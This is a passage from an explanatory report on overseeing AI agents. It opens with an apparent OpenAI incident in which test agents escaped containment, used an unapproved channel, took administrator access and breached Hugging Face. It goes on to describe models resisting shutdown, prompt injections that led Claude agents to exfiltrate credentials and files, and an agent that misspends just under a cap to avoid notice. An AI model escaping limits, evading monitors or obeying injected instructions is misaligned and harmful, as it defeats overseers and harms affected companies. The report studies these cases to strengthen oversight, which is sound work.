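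The staff also didn't share what they knew. One team had seen agents communicating through an unapproved channel in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the channel or its significance. Those leaders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service and treated this as a security problem. They closed the gaps they found and rebuilt the service.

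That halted the service but not the agents. When the tests resumed on 7 July, agents had the same kind of tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out, and some were back on the internet by the next day. The restart left the cause in place, as do restores that repeat a mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the later breach mainly as a security issue, and only afterward as a result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

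Pressure to keep going may have been part of the difficulty. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The incident held OpenAI up for much longer than a pause in June would have. By late August the company had paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

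The on-call staff may have had understandable reasons for not pausing the test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts they had investigated and correctly dismissed, and a network scan during a hacking test may well be routine. But pausing one test causes little disruption, and powerful agents active outside their permitted area can do a great deal of harm. By the formula above, a pause was probably worthwhile even if the staff thought a serious failure unlikely. OpenAI's technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

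However, a pause in June might not have prevented the breach. If the responders had stopped the test, repaired the service and started again, they would have been in the same position as on 7 July, only earlier. Stopping mainly gives responders time, and somebody has to use it to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

### Stopping every copy and cleaning up

The halt in July took ten days rather than happening at once. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the activity, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. The last copy was found on 29 July. OpenAI says that copy received little traffic, which may be why staff overlooked it.

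For a company with many teams and many versions of a model, t₃ therefore depends on having an up-to-date list of what is running and where. The list has to include runs that a scheduler will start automatically, helper agents that other agents have launched, and copies that a researcher set up for a side project. OpenAI is building tools that can halt runs across the company by agent, by type of work or by test.

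Some tests have found models interfering with attempts to shut them down, so the halt should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

An abrupt halt can also do damage. If an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, ending its process may leave customers unable to log in. A company can prepare by giving the harness a safe way to pause each kind of task, such as finishing or reversing the current transfer first. This is much easier for familiar tasks than for whatever an agent has started on its own.

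Clean-up matters because an agent's effects can outlast it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Later that day, they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them. This work reduces R in the formula and requires a good record of what the agents changed.

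### What the production safeguards would have flagged

OpenAI had safeguards that might have stopped the agents much earlier, but it had turned several off for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. One was auto-review, a system in its coding product in which a second model checks tool calls before they run if they need special permission. It can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. Because the check comes before the action, all three delays are close to zero for any call it blocks.

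After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the affected runs. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, had not covered the tests either. OpenAI reports that the version of these monitors in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

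These safeguards observed nothing, so the first factor in the catch rate was zero. That was avoidable, and extending existing monitors to internal tests is an obvious improvement. The evidence is weaker on how well those monitors would have recognised the failure.

Hindsight affects the result for the reasoning monitors most. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. It has not explained how much of that improvement went into the version it describes as currently deployed. Detecting a failure that developers have already studied is weak evidence that a monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. The result for auto-review is more informative because OpenAI presents auto-review as a production system that already existed and does not mention adapting it to the incident.

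OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either result. It chose runs that it already knew had gone wrong, so the experiments cannot show how often the same systems would have flagged agents that stayed within the rules. This is a particular problem in a hacking test. OpenAI also reports that the filters it uses to block dangerous hacking requests from customers would have flagged high-risk output from the test as unsafe. But much of that output was presumably the work the agents were supposed to do, and if a filter flags the whole test, it gives responders little help in finding the runs that went beyond it.

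Auto-review can block an action by itself, but someone has to be convinced to act on an alert to the security team, so an alert would have led to the same kind of decision as on 27 June. More detailed evidence, such as an agent's own reasoning about attacking an outside company, would probably have been harder to dismiss than a network alert.

### Stopping by default

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof in favor of pausing. Its monitors are now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

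The rule limits t₂. If it had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and the alert had reached staff at once, they would have had to pause the activity by 12:33. The agents read the 956 secrets about two hours later, at about 14:43. But staff would also have needed to know what to pause, and OpenAI only later connected that alert to the hacking test. Stopping by default works best when staff can stop a whole category of work before finding the run responsible.

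The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. A strict reading would have required a pause, because the alert was not false and the responders had already traced it to agents in the test. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as OpenAI's example of a violation of a critical security boundary, and the staff on duty might not have put a network scan in that category. If staff have to recognise what an unfamiliar event means before they can judge its severity, the rule has the same weakness as the decision it replaces.

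A cruder rule could avoid some of this, for example by requiring a pause whenever anyone confirms that an agent has acted outside its permitted area, whether or not the action seems important. Nuclear emergency procedures similarly prescribe actions for symptoms that operators can see without knowing the cause. Such a rule would have applied in May, when a team saw agents on the internet without permission. It would also cause many unnecessary pauses, which are tolerable in an internal test but much less so for an agent that customers depend on.

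OpenAI's plan also includes clearer rules for who may approve a restart. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, staff had fixed the known vulnerability but had not explained why agents in a test had taken over a company service.

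## Common-mode failures: why several safeguards can miss the same thing

Every safeguard misses some failures, so companies combine several. If a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1% of failures, and the reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss the ones the monitor missed, then together they miss only 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once, so the share of failures they all miss can be many times higher.

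### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a single number, β (beta), the fraction of a component's failures that also strike all of its backups. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, call this one of the oldest models of common causes. If each of n safeguards misses a share Q of failures, the share that gets past all of them is approximately

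βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

Here βQ is the share that every safeguard misses for the same reason, and the rest is coincidence. The table uses Q = 1%.

| Number of safeguards | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

With β = 0.1, the pair misses about 11 times as many failures as it would if their failures were independent, and adding a third safeguard barely helps. Halving β to 0.05 would help much more, lowering the pair's miss rate to 0.059%. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) reports that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

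This applies to safeguards that already miss few failures. If each one misses 30% of failures and β is still 0.1, two together miss 10.3% and three miss 5.0%, so the third is well worth adding. Many of the monitors tested on agents so far are closer to the 30% case.

### Where estimates of β come from

Engineers estimate β from operating records when they have them. A company could do the same for its agents by comparing the known failures its monitor missed with those its reviewers missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because a failure that got past every safeguard enters the records only if something else reveals it, such as a customer's complaint.

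Without failure records, experts score a system's defences against shared causes. Shorthill and colleagues describe a method that grades hardware on eight points, including separation, testing and safety culture, and converts the grades into a β between 0.001 and 0.3. For software, they raised the upper limit to 0.999 because backup copies often run the same code and so contain the same faults.

Expert scores can also go out of date. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, examined the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The checklist reflects the technology of the time when experts wrote it and emphasises design defences, but the main common causes in railway safety records were operational.

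Both methods describe causes that engineers have already seen or thought of. A company that measures a β of 0.1 on lost instructions and crashed tools still doesn't know how many of its safeguards a new kind of failure would defeat.

### Common-mode and novel failures

A common-mode failure doesn't have to be novel, and a novel failure may defeat only one safeguard.

| | Defeats one safeguard | Defeats several at once |
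|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A long transcript exceeds the monitor's context window, so the monitor never reads the end. A check on the number of charges still finds the double booking. | One setting switches off both a filter and the log of what the filter would have flagged. |
| Novel | An agent declares its business closed. A monitor that looks for tool errors raises no alarm, but a check on daily sales does. | An agent raises its score by adding orders from outside its task. Neither the fixed rules nor the AI monitor flags it. |

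Both examples in the right-hand column are real. The setting was the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and the extra orders come from Kezendirane's test of monitors.

Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into a root cause, which is why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which is why several failed together. On the contractor platforms, the root cause was that the filters were off, and the coupling factor was that the log depended on the same setting.

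The distinction is useful because a company can look for coupling factors without predicting any root cause. Rausand's list includes the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For agent oversight, the equivalents might be the same underlying model, prompt, transcript and login. Two monitors that both read only the agent's transcript share a weakness, whatever the agent does wrong.

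### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Safeguards that share no parts might still miss the same thing. From the late 1970s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having people write several versions of a program separately and choosing each result by a vote among the versions. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

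Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in over 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

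Algirdas Avižienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They blamed the result on casual methods, classroom programmers, inadequate testing and a small programming problem. In their own experiment with six programs, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input. They said the critics had not tested whether the critics' programs failed independently. They also said their own versions had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available.

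The reply is one side's account of a heated dispute, but its best evidence is a separate NASA-led project with 20 programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that project reached the same conclusion as they had, and one of their critics was on the team. The objection about students still partly holds, since all of these experiments used them.

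Redundancy can still help. Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. Knight and Leveson objected only to relying on the far lower rates that would be expected if the versions failed independently.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. If two people write their versions separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

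P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their mean failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice, then, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though they were developed separately.

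The same reasoning applies to safeguards, with failures in place of inputs. Suppose 2% of failures are hard to see, and a safeguard has a 50% chance of catching each of these but always catches the rest. It misses 1% of failures overall. Two such safeguards both miss a hard failure 25% of the time, so together they miss 0.5% of all failures, which is 50 times the 0.01% we would expect if their misses were independent. Adding a third such safeguard lowers the combined miss rate to 0.25%.

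These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because it is hard to estimate how much difficulty varies. Companies can't easily prove independence by testing either. By the rule of three, to show that a pair of safeguards misses no more than 0.01% of failures, a company would have to test the pair on 30,000 real failures and find that none got past both. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

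Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed with deliberately different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the versions are less likely to fail together. For example, a monitor that reads transcripts and a check on the outcome tend to miss different failures.

### Language models often make the same mistakes

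AI agents make it easy to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents in 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed 200 entry tests were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of these tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

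Voting among three programs still helped, lowering the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. These results come from one old and widely known problem, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

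*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers directly, using two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and one with 349. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

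Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading both an agent and its monitor may therefore reduce the errors each makes while increasing the share of those errors they have in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models adds to a single one. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

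effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an error correlation of φ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

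Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a different task with fixed correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten open-weight models equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

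### One model checking another

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions wrong, and the model reviewing its work would have got 50 of them wrong too. If the reviewer would have given the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those 50, it approves 30 mistakes. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, 33% of the time, it would approve about 17. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

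For monitors with a miss rate of Q and a correlation of φ between their misses, the share that both miss is

Q² + φQ(1 − Q)

If two monitors each miss 1% of failures and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.39, both will miss the same failure about 0.4% of the time, 40 times the rate if their misses were independent. The correlation may be quite different for agent transcripts, since Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, but there is little reason to assume it is zero.

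Choosing a monitor from another company helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies.

Changing what the monitor sees may matter more. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it could not read the agent's reasoning. Combining different kinds of checks can also help. Dubey's outcome checks caught many failures that the behaviour monitor missed.

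How a company combines its monitors' results also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A company overseeing agents can investigate whenever any monitor objects, which catches more failures than a majority vote but also produces more false alarms.

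Even that rule fails when every model is wrong, as happened on the remaining 1.6% of questions. If 15 independent models each got 30% of questions wrong, all of them would be wrong on only about one question in 70 million.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that work as a team can share another weakness: each one leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders to emergencies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI agents.

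In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

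With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing about 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

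The transcripts suggest a reason for the sepsis result. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem even when they discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. This is fairly strong evidence, but it is a correlation, and the AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

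Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but not reliably across tasks. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

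In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32. The combination also worked in the recommender task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

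All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedies may work differently with other developers' models. Naming a lead makes it more likely that an agent tests the whole program, but the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it may still overlook whatever that model tends to overlook.

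## Safeguards that respond to effects instead of causes

A monitor helps only if it recognises a failure, and several monitors can all miss the same one. A limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on recognising the failure. If the bank declines every payment above $500, it will block a $5,000 payment whether the agent attempted it because of a lost instruction, an unknown bug or a plan of its own.

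Safeguards that respond to effects are the strongest reason to expect that oversight built for predictable failures will also stop unpredictable ones. Agents can go wrong in many ways, but most serious harm requires one of a few actions, such as spending money, deleting data, sending something out or gaining access to another system. A company can list those actions without knowing what might cause them. The list doesn't cover some harms, such as those from people relying on faulty code or bad advice.

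### Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry reorganised its emergency procedures along these lines after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Another reading led the operators to believe that the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

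The procedures of the time made this kind of error more likely. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment named in the procedure was out of order. *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*, which Pacific Northwest Labs wrote for the US regulator, mentions the need to also cover emergencies that were more likely but less severe than those in the existing procedures.

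Nuclear plants then adopted symptom-based procedures. Operators watch a few conditions that any serious accident will disturb, such as core cooling, pressure and the state of the containment building, and restore whichever one is failing. If the coolant is close to boiling, they add water, even if no one has found the leak. These procedures still require instruments that measure the right conditions. At Three Mile Island, no instrument directly showed how much water covered the core.

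### Beyond the design basis

Operators also need equipment that works. Engineers choose a plant's permanent safety equipment to handle design-basis accidents, such as a pipe break of a given size, which the plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. The design basis also specifies the external hazards a plant must survive, such as a flood of a given height. A plant may have little protection against anything worse.

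In March 2011, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) required every US nuclear plant to prepare for external events beyond its design basis.

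Staff guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out three phases for keeping a plant's core and spent fuel cool and its containment intact. The plant relies first on its installed equipment, then on portable equipment kept on the site, and finally on help from elsewhere. The plans have to work even if every reactor on the site loses power and its normal source of cooling water at the same time. Because the plans start from this common-mode failure, planners don't have to predict what will cause it.

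When US plants reassessed their flood risks with newer methods, the results sometimes exceeded what the plants had been built for, according to a paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so there was good reason not to trust the design basis. However, the portable equipment has not yet faced an event like Fukushima, and someone has to store the pumps where a flood can't reach them and be able to connect them in time.

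### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent's design basis is the set of failures that its developers have tested for and tuned their monitors to detect. A company can protect against other failures by restricting the effects the agent can have.

The oldest such restriction is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that a job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies have usually set access by role, because nobody could issue an employee new permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out which permissions each task requires and withhold credentials for anything else. The agent then cannot misuse the withheld credentials, however well it reasons.

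*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply this. For the travel-booking agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | No tool for deleting accounts |
| When it can use them | Payment only after the customer has chosen a flight |
| What it can ask them to do | Payment only to the airline, and only up to the quoted price |
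| What data it gets back | The last four digits of the customer's card |
| What it can delegate | A helper agent that compares prices cannot pay |

To set these limits, the company has to know what the task needs but not how the agent might fail, so the limits can work for novel failures. But needs change during a task, and permissions broad enough for every task will exceed what any single task requires. Leaving the choice to the agent is not a good solution. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

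Other limits apply to speed. A rate limit might allow an agent 20 emails an hour. A delay holds a hard-to-reverse action so that people have time to cancel it. In the inbox experiment, a mail server that stored deleted messages for 30 days would have let people recover every deleted message, whether or not the summary had kept the instruction to wait.

Network isolation limits where an agent can send data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harmful prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences had little to detect because the request came from a legitimate user. Blocking outside connections, or keeping the credentials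 out of the agent's reach, would have stopped the transfer however the request was worded.

Companies often ask users to approve an AI agent's risky actions. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it makes a bad request easy to miss. When Anthropic confined the agent to its workspace and blocked network access by default, the number of requests fell by 84%. Firm limits can make human review more useful by leaving people fewer decisions to make.

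*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes least privilege as one of the clearest points of agreement on managing agents. It notes that official frameworks treat least privilege as a baseline, though it is not yet an enforceable rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that detailed permission control was still uncommon in practice.

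### A spending cap and three failures

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a payment card with a limit of $2,000 a day. The bank enforces the limit, and the agent cannot change it. A declined payment alerts staff, who stop the agent the same day. An accountant also reviews the account every seven days. The company can lose at most 7 × $2,000 = $14,000 before a review.

| Failure | What the agent does | Loss |
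|---|---|---|
| Familiar: a loop | Tries to spend $20,000 a minute until the bank declines a payment | $2,000 |
| Novel: a misunderstanding nobody foresaw | Confuses boxes with single items and wastes $600 a day | $4,200 |
| Strategic | Misspends $1,990 a day, because it expects a declined payment to attract attention | $13,930 |

The loop reaches the cap in six seconds. In the earlier example without a cap, the same loop cost $800,000 even though an alarm went off after one minute. The strategic agent does the most damage here because it takes the cap into account, but it still can't exceed $14,000.

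The bank stops every payment above the cap, whatever caused it, so for these payments the cap works almost as well against unpredictable failures as against predictable ones. The cap doesn't stop smaller payments. In the second and third cases, the accountant has to notice the loss, and without the weekly review the agent could misspend up to $730,000 a year.

The cap also has to cover every way money can leave the company. If the agent can start ten helpers and each has its own card, the company could lose $140,000 a week. Even a legitimate $3,000 order now has to wait for somebody to approve it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these wrongful refusals and the burden on users, alongside the attacks that a limit prevents.

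### A leaked secret

A spending cap doesn't limit harm that involves no spending. Suppose the same agent includes the password to the customer database in an email to a supplier. Any rate limit would allow a single email, and nobody can reliably take it back. Limiting the volume of outgoing data wouldn't help much either, because one megabyte a day is enough to send 25,000 passwords of 40 characters. The damage depends on what other people do with the password, so no limit on the agent's later actions can cap the damage.

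Isolation is also weaker here, because a useful agent usually has to communicate with something. Anthropic describes another case in which a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter worked as intended, but it allowed the uploads because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to run. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there, and it changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own credential.

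It is safer to limit what someone could do with a leaked secret. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an agent that uploads code with a special-purpose credential. A service outside the agent's environment checks each upload, for instance that it goes to the right branch of the project, and only then attaches the real credential. If the agent leaked its own credential, an outsider could do much less with it than with the real one.

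This doesn't work for information that the agent needs to read. An agent that books travel may have to enter a customer's passport number, which is harder to cancel than a password.

### Protection tuned to the expected sparks

The theory of highly optimized tolerance raises a more general objection to relying on protection designed in advance. In this theory, systems that make the best use of limited resources become robust to the disturbances their designers expected and very sensitive to others. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a forest where a spark burns every tree connected to the place where it lands. Firebreaks contain the fire but take up land, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are likely.

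Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best arrangement mathematically. If the forest is a long strip, the best length for a patch between two firebreaks is proportional to

1/√p

where p is the chance of a spark per kilometre in that area. Where sparks are nine times as likely, patches should be a third as long.

Suppose the strip is 120 km long and the forester can build 15 firebreaks, which make 16 patches. One spark lands each year, with a 90% chance of hitting the western half and a 10% chance of hitting the eastern half. The best design has twelve 5 km patches in the west and four 15 km patches in the east. A fire then burns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 km on average, compared with 7.5 km if all the patches are the same length.

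The next table shows what happens if the sparks don't fall as expected. It also includes a compromise of ten patches in the west and six in the east.

| Design | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, both halves equally likely | Average fire, 90% of sparks in the east | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned (12 and 4 patches) | 6.0 km | 10.0 km | 14.0 km | 15 km |
| Compromise (10 and 6) | 6.4 km | 8.0 km | 9.6 km | 10 km |
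| Even (8 and 8) | 7.5 km | 7.5 km | 7.5 km | 7.5 km |

The tuned forest does best under the expected conditions and worst under the others. It is also more sensitive to construction mistakes. If one eastern firebreak has a gap, a fire there can burn 30 km, compared with 15 km in the even forest. Carlson and Doyle found the same two weaknesses in simulations on a 32-by-32 grid.

Overseeing agents involves similar choices. In the earlier audit example, concentrating reviews on payment runs made bad runs easier to find there but harder to find elsewhere. Limits on effects can be just as uneven. A company that has lost money to runaway agents may cap spending carefully but leave outgoing data almost unrestricted. The unnoticed internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was also a gap in containment.

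The objection is weaker for limits than for reviews. The forester has a fixed number of firebreaks, and a company has a fixed number of reviewers, so more protection in one place means less in another. A spending cap takes hardly any staff time once a bank enforces it, and adding a limit on outgoing data doesn't weaken the cap. The main drawback of a further limit is the legitimate work it blocks.

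A little caution can also limit large fires while adding little to the average loss. In the table, the compromise burns only 0.4 km more than the tuned design in an average year, but its largest fire is a third smaller. Newman and colleagues found something similar on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The design with the best average left 90.4% of the forest standing, while more cautious designs left 90.0% or 88.8% but made very large fires much rarer. They expected the cautious designs to cope better with unexpected sparks too, but did not test this.

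Carlson and Doyle stress that their toy forest model does not realistically represent any particular system. *Re-inventing Willis* criticises another of their results, that fire sizes follow a power law, because they had to assume other power laws to derive it. The fragility doesn't depend on that result, since it appears in the 120 km strip, where the only assumptions are a limited number of firebreaks and a wrong forecast.

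### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that people can control AI in much the same ways as earlier technologies. They see only a limited role for training a model to behave well, and expect that people who had to approve its every action would end up doing so without real scrutiny. They favor methods between these extremes that engineers already use, including fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, automatic stops like those on stock exchanges, least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) and reversible actions.

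Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences to lie outside the model, in the systems that a misused or misbehaving AI would have to attack. They call the overall strategy resilience, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. A hospital that patches its software and keeps offline backups is better protected whether the threat is a criminal, a faulty update or a rogue agent.

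Safety engineers have started applying their existing methods to AI. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a technique from safety-critical industries that treats people and machines as one control structure and looks for ways control could break down.

The incidents of 2026 support part of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conclude that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This judgement is made in hindsight, but it is more plausible for a closed network connection than for a monitor, because a monitor would have had to recognise what the agents were doing.

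Kapoor and Narayanan also revised some of their views. In their 2025 essay, they expected that a badly behaved system would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. In 2026 the harm came from the tests themselves, and they acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and will need continued investment as agents improve.

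### When the agent looks for gaps

The main reply to the normal-technology argument is that a capable agent, unlike a flood, may try one route after another until something works. Suppose an agent's environment has 50 possible ways out, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a usable gap. A failure that hits one at random has a 1% chance of getting through, but an agent that tries all 50 has about a 40% chance of finding a usable gap.

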